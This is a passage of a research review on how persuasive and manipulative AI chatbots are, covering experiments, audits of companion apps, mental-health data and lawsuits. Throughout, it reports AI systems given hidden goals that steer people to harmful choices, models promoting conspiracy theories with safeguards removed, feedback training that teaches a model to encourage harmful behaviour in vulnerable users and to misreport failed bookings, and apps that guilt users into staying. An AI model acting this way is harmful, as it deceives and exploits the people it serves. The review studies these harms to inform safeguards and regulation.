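| *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* | More than 1 month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert experiments | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

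These figures suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then much more slowly. If it had kept shrinking at the rate measured over the first month of the *Science* trial, less than a thousandth would have been left after ten months. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and questions. Conversation may not make persuasion more durable. In the immigration experiment, a three-minute video of a teacher kept 56% of its effect after five weeks, nearly the same share as the chatbot.

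Some of the earlier evidence that AI persuasion lasts came from a 2024 paper in *Science*, in which conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. *Science* has since alerted readers to problems with the paper's public dataset and its participant screening (Retraction Watch, *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). According to the notice on EurekAlert!, the authors say their corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, but the journal was still evaluating them.

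The effects of persuasion fade quickly, which limits what an AI can do to an election. This offers little protection against small-scale harm, because people can act before the effects fade. The people who gave to Save the Children after talking to the AI were no more generous than anyone else a few months later, but they had already donated. Similarly, a finance officer who is persuaded to transfer money and regrets it the next morning may be too late to stop the transfer.

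These follow-ups also provide little evidence about a chatbot that someone uses every day, whose influence, as Barnes pointed out, has to last only until the next conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

### The problem of getting attention

The researchers paid participants in all of these experiments. An expert commenting on the *Science* trial for Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that payment, informed consent and a briefing make such a trial unlike a real campaign. Participants in that trial could stop after two exchanges without losing their basic fee, yet the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. So people seem willing to keep talking about politics with an AI once they have started, but the trial can't show how many would start outside a paid survey.

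Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of persuading one voter by dividing the cost of getting one person to take in the message by the share of those people who change their mind. For example, if it cost $6.50 to get someone into a conversation and 13 in every 100 people then changed their mind, each persuaded voter would cost $50.

Using real campaign costs, they calculated the figures that Simon cites, $48 to $74 for AI (he gives $75) and $100 for traditional methods. Despite the lower price, they concluded that AI did not yet pose a much greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods. A campaign can reach more people by buying more television advertising, but it has no equally simple way to get millions of voters to talk to its chatbot.

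The estimate assumed that AI and campaign advertisements were about equally persuasive once people paid attention. The newer models that Chen, Kalla and Le tested on immigration were one and a half times as persuasive as the advertisement. If getting people's attention still costs the same, the estimated cost would fall by about a third, to between $32 and $49.

The price of attention matters much less to someone who needs to reach only one person. A campaign that wants 10,000 votes must pay $480,000 to $740,000 at these rates and find enough people who are willing to talk. A criminal who hopes to gain $1 million from one finance officer could spend $50,000 to get her attention and still make a large profit if the scheme worked. Reading messages from strangers may also be part of her job. The attention bottleneck is therefore a strong objection to claims about elections and a weaker one to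 claims about small-scale harm, though getting the officer's attention doesn't guarantee that she would do what the criminal wants.

### Opinions and actions

People can agree with a policy and still do nothing to support it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions in experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade each person to support one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition.

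After a conversation of about seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group that had chatted about a neutral topic. In a second experiment with different strategies, the difference was 19.7 points. That is about one extra signature for every five to eight people. These results are a direct measurement of p in the harm formula for a harmless act by someone who is already listening.

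The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few versions and strategies, a moderate correlation is still possible; the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. More tellingly, arguing with facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions and the least effective for getting signatures. It added 16.2 points to the signature rate, compared with 23.7 for an AI that could combine every strategy.

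Claim density may therefore be a poor guide to whether an AI can get people to act. In the donation experiment, the AI also used facts, but about what a gift would achieve, and it still easily outperformed the human canvassers. AI's advantage over people seems to extend to small actions, even if the reasons differ.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. The AI seems to have got supporters to do something they were already inclined to do, which campaigners call mobilization.

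The stakes were also low. Participants in the petition experiments could give away a bonus of at most £4, and signing a petition took a minute and led to some unwanted email. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether the effects carry over to higher-stakes behaviour, such as vaccination.

### Why little AI persuasion is visible

Tadepalli and Linch both take the scarcity of visible AI persuasion as evidence that it is weak. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. If these conversations were as powerful as the experiments suggest, the argument goes, someone should have noticed the results.

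But the experiments predict very little visible change. Suppose a campaign persuades 2% of voters to talk to its chatbot a month before an election, each conversation moves them by 13 points, and 40% of the effect remains on election day. Average opinion across the electorate then shifts by about a tenth of a point, which no poll could detect. The lack of visible results is good evidence that AI persuasion has not reached many people, but little evidence of how persuasive AI is when someone listens.

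The absence of clear signs is even weaker evidence against private influence on a few people. Absence of evidence matters less when the evidence was unlikely to appear. If AI were swaying whole electorates, we might have, say, an 80% chance of seeing clear signs of it, so seeing none would cut the odds that it is happening to a fifth of what they were. If AI were swaying a few officials in private, the chance might be only 10%, so seeing no signs would lower the odds by just a tenth. The percentages are guesses, but private influence is surely much harder to detect. Even on a public forum, the Zurich researchers' AI accounts argued with Reddit users for months before the moderators told those users about the experiment.

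This reply is not evidence for the targeting view, since nobody has shown that the unseen influence exists. The damage from a private conversation is also often visible to others. A company notices that $1 million is missing, and a family may notice that a relative has given away his savings. Records of losses and injuries are therefore a better place to look for small-scale harm than opinion polls, though they would not include the case of an official who made a disastrous decision and still believes it was his own idea.

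### From an average opinion to one harmful act

The experiments show that a lack of skill no longer limits AI persuasion much. An AI can keep a stranger's attention for ten minutes, make a stronger case than a trained professional and get some people to act on it. But the average effect of 13 points was on policy opinions, so we can't infer from it what an AI could talk someone into when that person has a lot to lose.

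People whose savings or jobs are at risk will probably argue back more than survey participants do, and they usually know more about their own affairs than about most policies. In the expert experiments, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the AI's advantage may shrink further when it talks to a finance officer about payments.

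The petition results also offer some reassurance, because the AI mostly got people to act on views they already held, and hardly anyone wants to harm themselves. But people can be deceived into acting against their interests. A finance officer who sends money to a criminal usually believes she is paying a genuine bill, so the criminal only has to change what she believes about the invoice, not her goals. Participants in these experiments were poor at telling false claims from true ones, although they were judging claims about public policy and had no colleague to ask or invoice to check.

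The averages may be too low for some people. They leave out the influence of a chatbot that someone has trusted for a year, and they may hide large differences between people. For example, the 1.9 points left after ten months could mean that one person in seven kept the full effect and everyone else went back to their old opinion.

Experiments of this size also can't rule out rare but severe harm. In the donation experiment, 1,528 people talked to the AI. Even if none of them had gone on to do something ruinous, the true rate could be as high as about one in 500, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of participants. At that rate, a persuader with 20 targets would usually harm none of them, while a chatbot with the same effect on 10 million users would harm about 20,000.

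## What experiments on manipulation show

An AI with a hidden goal can steer people towards bad choices, and adding psychological tactics seems to make little difference. Most of the persuaders in the previous experiments argued for policies a reasonable person might support. In other experiments, researchers told an AI to work against the person it was talking to, or to promote a falsehood.

### A hidden goal

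In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 adults to make three imaginary decisions each. Half made shopping decisions, choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The other half decided how to cope with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that might not exist, one that went over budget, and one with a low initial price and recurring fees. The harmful ways of coping were avoidance, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. The option a participant rated highest counted as their choice.

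The AI was GPT-4o in one of three versions. The neutral version was instructed to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of moving the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of 11 manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. The table gives the share of decisions that shifted to a harmful option.

| Version of the AI | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
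|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The hidden goal raised the share of harmful shifts by about 33 percentage points in financial decisions and 30 in emotional ones. (Slightly different figures in the paper's abstract would put the financial effect at about 27 points.) Some people who shifted were no worse off, because the count includes switches from one harmful option to another. But users of the two manipulative versions also missed out on good advice. The neutral AI led people to switch to the good option in 32% of financial decisions, compared with about 5% for each manipulative version.

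The list of tactics had no measurable effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. With 114 financial decisions in each manipulative group, the tactics could have raised the rate of harmful shifts by up to 11 percentage points or lowered it by up to 15. Even the version without the list had the participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the weaknesses that went with them, so the comparison tests whether adding a list of tactics helps, not whether exploiting a person's weaknesses does.

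Most of the listed tactics that the third version used were pleasant, and a filter that looked for lies would have missed nearly all of its manipulation. In emotional decisions, 46% of its replies tried to attach good feelings to the harmful option, while only 2% contained invented information. In financial decisions, the figures were 30% and 4%.

Few participants mentioned suspicion when the researchers asked for their overall impressions. In the financial group, 13% of those who talked to the version with only a hidden goal said it seemed to have an ulterior motive, as did 29% of those who talked to the version with the list. In the emotional group, the figures were 8% and 10%. At least three-quarters of every group called the AI helpful. Lachman's nurse would have similar trouble telling whether her employer had given the chatbot the goal of filling shifts.

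The study offers little help in finding susceptible people. Sabour and colleagues tested 27 background factors, including age, personality and trust in AI, in each half of the experiment. Two of the 54 tests were statistically significant, including one for low self-esteem in financial decisions, but two or three would be expected by chance alone.

### Advertisements inside the answers

A company might give a chatbot a hidden goal for ordinary commercial reasons. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred users' interests, demographics and personality from what they typed and worked suitable products into its answers. They gave 179 participants a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements.

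Even with the label, 49% of participants noticed no advertisements. Some noticed the products but didn't think of them as advertising. Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. Those who were shown the label found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Once they knew what the chatbot had been doing, participants called the practice manipulative.

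People object to hidden advertising in a chatbot but often fail to spot it. Very few participants clicked the label to learn more. Several asked the chatbot about the advertisements instead, which is useful only if the chatbot answers honestly. The experiment was about how people perceive such a chatbot, so it doesn't show how many would have bought anything.

### Belief in conspiracy theories

An AI can also persuade people of things that are almost certainly false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

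The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points, so arguing for the truth was not clearly more persuasive on average. The safeguards in the standard GPT-4o made no practical difference in the second experiment, where it produced almost the same effects and tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to.

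Every participant had a persuasive conversation with the AI, so there was no control group without one. Because participants were randomly assigned, the gap of about 26 points between the two groups must come from what the AI argued. But dividing that gap into a rise in one group and a fall in the other assumes that beliefs would not have changed otherwise, which Costello and colleagues say was the case in earlier studies.

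True arguments were more likely to produce very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. This is reassuring if people do something drastic only after a large change of mind, although the case for the theory still moved one person in 14 that far. One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour before talking to the AI, and 99% confident afterwards.

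A second conversation corrected the false claims, and that participant's confidence fell to 10%. In the first experiment, the correction lowered participants' belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to about 3 points below the starting level.

The conditions for a correction were unusually good. People learned straight after the deception that the AI had misled them, and the correction addressed the AI's specific claims. Victims of a private deception may never get such a correction, or may get it only after they have lost money.

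In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. Hearing the case against the theory reduced the proportion who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that proportion by only about 9 points, even with the two models that had the largest effect on sharing, and those increases could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public, where a false claim can damage their reputation. A private purchase or bank transfer doesn't carry that risk, so this caution may not protect people from small-scale harm.

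Costello and colleagues also examined which people the AI moved most. The estimated gap between the effects of the two arguments was 39 points in the most movable quarter of participants and 18 in the least movable quarter. People who trusted AI were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to move. Age, politics and religion made no clear difference. A persuader who could identify the most movable quarter might therefore achieve roughly one and a half times the average effect, but the usual demographic data would do little to help find them.

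### Accuracy instructions and refusals

Telling the AI to be accurate is a simple safeguard that worked fairly well. In the third experiment, the researchers instructed the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. This reduced its effect by roughly two-thirds when it promoted a theory, but made little difference when it argued against one. The fourth experiment compared four newer models that had permission to invent evidence.

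| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory (points) | Conversations in which it tried to | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 97% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 97% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 85% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

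The accuracy instruction made the AI less persuasive in two ways. In 15% of the conversations, the AI did not promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it, which lowered belief by 14 points. In the rest, it still argued for the theory but raised belief only 64% as much as it did without the instruction. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the AI's failure to promote the theory, but judging by their figures, its weaker arguments in the other conversations seem to have contributed slightly more, about 4 of the 7 points.

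This seems to conflict with the British experiments, in which accuracy had almost no bearing on persuasion. The results probably differ because both sides of a policy debate can draw on many true facts, while a false conspiracy theory has few to support it. An accuracy rule therefore protects people most from plainly false claims, such as a fake invoice, and would do less to stop a one-sided case for a bad investment.

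AI systems can also mislead people with true statements. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting a theory still raised belief by 11 to 12 points in the first two experiments and by 5 points in the third. The table also shows no link between how often a model made false claims and how much it persuaded people. Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims about half as often as Gemini 3 Pro but had a larger effect, though the two models differ in many other ways.

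GPT-5.2 provided the best safeguard. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6%. It did so even though its instructions allowed it to lie, so this behaviour must come from its training or other built-in safeguards. An accuracy instruction protects people only if whoever sets up the chatbot includes it, and a fraudster would leave it out.

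One model's refusals don't protect people from someone who uses a different model. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* tested a small open model after its researchers had removed its refusals. In the study, 835 people read texts on ten political issues. Texts from a version trained to persuade changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts from a version trained only on conspiracy material. GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. The researchers in the *Science* trial had also made a small open model more persuasive, but both studies tested political arguments, not attempts to cause harm.

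### Frequent manipulation and successful manipulation

A model that manipulates more often doesn't necessarily succeed more often. Google DeepMind tested this in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) presented the studies as research on the misuse of AI to change how people think and act. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, investments or food supplements. One version was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics, while the other was given only the goal and told not to deceive. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards.

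The researchers used a language model to count eight kinds of tactic in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. These rates are approximate, because the language model that did the counting was right in about 95% of clear cases but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time in a set of difficult ones.

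Using manipulative tactics more than three times as often brought no reliable benefit in the policy conversations. Both versions changed more minds and led more people to agree to sign a petition than the cards did, but neither clearly outperformed the other. The study measured four outcomes in each of the three subjects. It reports a clear advantage for explicit manipulation on two of the 12, which were strengthening people's existing preference between investments and reversing their preference between supplements.

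Some tactics may even have backfired. People were less likely to be persuaded of the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to be persuaded when it maligned others or encouraged people to distrust their own surroundings. These are only correlations. The AI may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting, and that resistance would then explain why the person was not persuaded.

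The results also varied by topic and country, so a test in one setting is a weak guide to another. The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, perhaps partly because the supplement cards were unusually persuasive. Indian participants were more willing than others to commit money in the policy and supplement studies, even though the AI strengthened their beliefs less.

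Experiments by Sabour et al. and Akbulut et al. both found that giving an AI a hidden goal was enough to produce most of the effect. But neither experiment included an AI that openly stated the same goal, so they can't show how much the secrecy contributed.

### How far small stakes carry over

The invented campaign at the start of the report needed to persuade one target in 20. In the experiment with imaginary purchases, giving the AI a hidden goal changed about one decision in three. That effect could shrink by a factor of more than six and still be large enough for the campaign, but nobody knows how much it would shrink if the money were real. The safest inference is that an AI can often steer someone who has no strong view and no reason to check its advice.

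Some options in the imaginary purchases were harmful, but participants were choosing for a made-up customer, and none of the products had a brand name they might recognize. A wrong choice had no consequences for them, so they had little reason to question an adviser who seemed helpful.

Participants in the DeepMind studies believed their choices would affect their bonuses, but the studies involved hardly any harm. In the investment task, they could keep a £1 bonus or invest it, which could double it or lose them 50p. Someone who invested after talking to the AI might have made a sensible choice. Investment was also the only subject in which the AI clearly increased the number of people who committed money. It did not reliably increase donations in the policy studies or spending on the supplements.

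Participants couldn't consult anyone or look anything up. The charities in the DeepMind studies were fictitious, so the researchers barred people from leaving the browser window to stop them searching for the charities. Outside an experiment, a finance officer can phone the supplier, and a saver can ask a relative or read the terms. These checks would make many real manipulations fail, unless the manipulator can talk the person out of making them.

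The experiments could also understate the danger for some people, such as a person in crisis who has confided in a chatbot for months. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness, and every participant was talking to a stranger. The measured effects are probably too high for a cautious professional deciding whether to approve a large payment, but they may be too low for an isolated user who has nobody else to ask.

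### Why experiments can't test the worst cases

Researchers may deceive volunteers only if the likely harm is small and they can put it right. People who know how an AI will try to manipulate them will respond differently, so experimenters often conceal the purpose and explain it afterwards. That explanation can correct a false belief about a fitness tracker, but not restore lost savings or undo an injury. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in such a study would be indefensible.

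This rule shaped all of the designs. Costello and colleagues used mock posts so that participants would not spread conspiracy theories online, and they corrected the AI's false claims before participants left. Those precautions were right, but they mean the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted or how people would have acted on them. Screening out ill or distressed volunteers protects them, but it also excludes the people we most need evidence about.

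Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems only if they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm", which researchers can't ethically inflict in an experiment. A company can therefore run an ethical experiment showing that its model changes people's minds and still not know whether the model is banned.

To detect a rare but serious harm in a trial, researchers would need many participants and would have to allow some of them to be harmed. If a manipulative chatbot led one user in 10,000 to do something ruinous, they would need 100,000 participants to expect ten such cases.

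Using simulated victims avoids the ethical problem, but they are a poor substitute for real people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the AI used manipulative tactics more often than it had with real people. In a new experiment, Peng and colleagues' digital twins failed to show a common human weakness. Simulations can help researchers find models that attempt manipulation, but researchers can't use them to reliably estimate how many people would give in.

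Researchers can get somewhat closer to real harm by studying companion apps that keep users from leaving, or by running fraud experiments in which nobody loses money. For the most serious outcomes, they have to rely on case reports, court records and surveys of people who already use these systems. This evidence includes people whom experiments leave out. But researchers didn't randomly assign these people to use a chatbot, so it is much harder to tell whether the chatbot caused the harm.

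## Harm to susceptible users of chatbots

A chatbot that makes most of its users slightly happier can still cause a breakdown in a few of them. This can happen without anyone intending the harm or choosing the victims, because a model that learns from its users' reactions can learn to treat susceptible people differently from everyone else.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a developer trains a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers then adjusted the first model towards the replies that got good ratings, and repeated the cycle several times.

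In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. Most users rated sound advice highly, but a minority, whom the researchers called "gameable", gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

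Suppose 2% of users are gameable. Ordinary users always give a thumbs-up to sound advice and never to encouragement, and gameable users do the reverse. A model that always gives sound advice gets a thumbs-up 98% of the time, and one that always encourages people gets one 2% of the time. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets one every time. Training will push the model toward that small gain of two percentage points if the conversation contains any clue to which group the user belongs to. In the main experiment, the gameable users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to target them when the researchers left that clue out.

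After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the tests did not reveal the problem. Mixing safety examples into the training improved its test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In a travel-booking task, though, the trained model stopped making false claims about failed bookings and started persuading users not to book at all.

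No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected problems. The experiment therefore shows that feedback training can produce this behaviour, but not that any company's chatbot has learned it.

Evidence from a real product supports part of the mechanism. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe potential for distortion was most common for beliefs about reality, where it appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

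In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more thumbs-up than average. Users therefore sometimes reward replies that a careful developer would want to discourage. The study measured the potential for harm, and in most cases had no information about what people did afterwards. It also doesn't show that training taught Claude to single out particular users.

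According to Psychiatric News, researchers found that ChatGPT often responds inappropriately to messages that suggest psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality. This is a failure to protect susceptible people, which is different from learning to target them. A developer could test for targeting by sending the chatbot the same question from users who differ only in how vulnerable they seem, and comparing its replies before and after training on ratings. Outsiders rarely have access to the earlier version, so they usually can't run the whole test.

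### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something worth staying for, and some acted as if the user needed permission to go. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them. The audit can't show whether the other companies designed these replies, or whether they came from training for engagement or from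 characters imitating clingy people in fiction.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. After a 15-minute chat, each participant said goodbye to a companion and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. People who got the polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. When the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say, people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other four tactics worked less well, but all kept people longer than the polite farewell did.

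Curiosity helped explain why the hint kept people longer. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. Enjoyment didn't explain why people carried on. About three-quarters of 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave.

An extra minute and a half of chatting is a trivial harm to someone who first used the chatbot 15 minutes earlier. The experiment can't show how the same message affects a lonely person who has used the app every night for a year. Such people may encounter the message more often, because users say goodbye more often in long conversations. In three sets of chatbot conversations that De Freitas and colleagues checked, 12% to 23% contained a goodbye, and the share could exceed half in very long conversations.

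### How many users show signs of trouble

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates what percentage of weekly ChatGPT users show each of three kinds of warning sign. The last column applies these percentages to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number at the time according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

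| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people are counted in more than one row. By 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so each number would be about an eighth higher if the percentages had stayed the same. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

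OpenAI's attachment figure of 0.15% is based on signs such as exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, and is not a count of people with a clinical dependence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the figure but uses a stricter definition of emotional dependence that includes craving, unhealthy submission and self-deception.

OpenAI also says that its detection system raises some false alarms. Because the signs are so rare, even a few false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose that only one user in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds every such user and wrongly flags six others in every 10,000 would still flag 0.07% of users, and six out of seven of those flags would be wrong. A detector can also miss people, so the true figure could be higher than 0.07%.

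We could not work out how many people ChatGPT had harmed even from a perfect count of its users in crisis, because its weekly users are about a tenth of the world's population and many of them would be in crisis even if chatbots did not exist.

Health records give more direct evidence of harm, because clinicians write down what they think made a patient worse. Danish researchers searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots, PsyPost reports. Notes describing potentially harmful use became more common over time. One of the researchers, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, told Neuroscience News that the cases they found were only a small fraction of the total, but that greater awareness among staff probably explained part of the rise.

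A newer American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center up to April 2026. It defined "AI psychosis" as chatbot use that worsened psychosis in a patient with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and excluded patients who only had delusions about AI. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that only a small fraction of patients met the definition, and that 61% of those who did were in their first episode of psychosis. People in a first episode may be unusually susceptible, but the 61% figure could also arise because they are younger and use chatbots more, or because their doctors ask more questions about what set off the illness.

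### What severe cases look like

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group collected from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them, or from their relatives and friends. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. In about half of those 102 reports, the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs.

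The consequences were often serious. Over half of all reports described social isolation, a third described the breakdown of a relationship, and 17% described the loss of a job. Four reports described a death by suicide. Among reports that included how long the person had used the chatbot, the median was 12 months, far longer than any of the persuasion experiments.

About a third of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but the true share may be higher because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people who reported their own experience, 55% had one, although only 8% had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Nobody verified the reports, and people with good experiences had no reason to contact the group, so the study can be used to describe severe cases but not to estimate how common they are.

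*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that every user studied had a chatbot that professed love or close friendship and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. When users expressed suicidal or violent thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged those thoughts, which can be helpful, but in many instances the chatbots made it easier to act on them. The users were not a representative sample.

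### Three court cases

In October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The claims in the three cases below are still disputed and unresolved.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for schoolwork, encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies causing his death and blames his "misuse" of the product. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports the company's claim that he told ChatGPT he had been having suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. The company also says the complaint quotes selectively from his chat logs, which are sealed. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*,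 an overview from late 2026, reports both sides' claims but no verdict.

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate's federal lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions and convinced him that she was trying to kill him. Her estate is suing separately in state court. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the Soelberg suit and let both continue, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. The judge ruled on whether the two suits overlapped too much, not on whether ChatGPT caused either death. If the claims are true, a user's private conversations with a chatbot also harmed someone who took no part in them.

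Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents sued OpenAI in October, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They allege that over three months ChatGPT drew him from Stoic philosophy into increasingly dark ideas about life and death. They say he had no history of mental illness and had not used the chatbot excessively before. This is only the family's account so far, but if a court accepts it, the case will be important evidence that serious harm isn't confined to people who were already ill.

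Some cases will be settled without a finding on whether the chatbot caused the harm. TRT Haber's *Araştırma* reports that Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that faced similar suits, settled in January 2026 and has barred users under 18 from chatting with its characters.

### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

Chatbot use can be a result of illness as well as a cause. Someone who is losing sleep and withdrawing from friends has more hours to fill and fewer people to talk to. Chatbots are also so common that many people who become ill must be using one by coincidence. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a survey in which 52% of Americans used a chatbot every week. If 100,000 Americans had a first psychotic episode in a year, we would expect about 52,000 of them to be weekly users even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis.

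A chatbot may still contribute to psychosis in someone who was already ill. According to a psychiatrist quoted in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, psychosis often begins when something stressful happens to a person with an underlying vulnerability, and a chatbot could be that trigger or make a developing episode worse. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that vulnerability and heavy use combine with the chatbot's flattery and false statements. A flattering chatbot agrees with a strange idea that a friend might question and adds detail to it, and the person returns with a stronger version.

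One published case is consistent with this account. PsyPost describes a 26-year-old medical professional who developed a delusion while using a chatbot. She had never had psychosis before and understood how the technology worked. But she had depression and anxiety, took prescribed stimulants and had a family history of mental health problems, so the chatbot was one of several possible causes.

If 20 out of 1,000 vulnerable people would have a breakdown in a given year anyway, and a chatbot raises that number to 40, it has caused 20 breakdowns, but medical records may not show which 20. A court has to decide whether the chatbot caused a particular person's breakdown, which is harder than detecting the overall increase.

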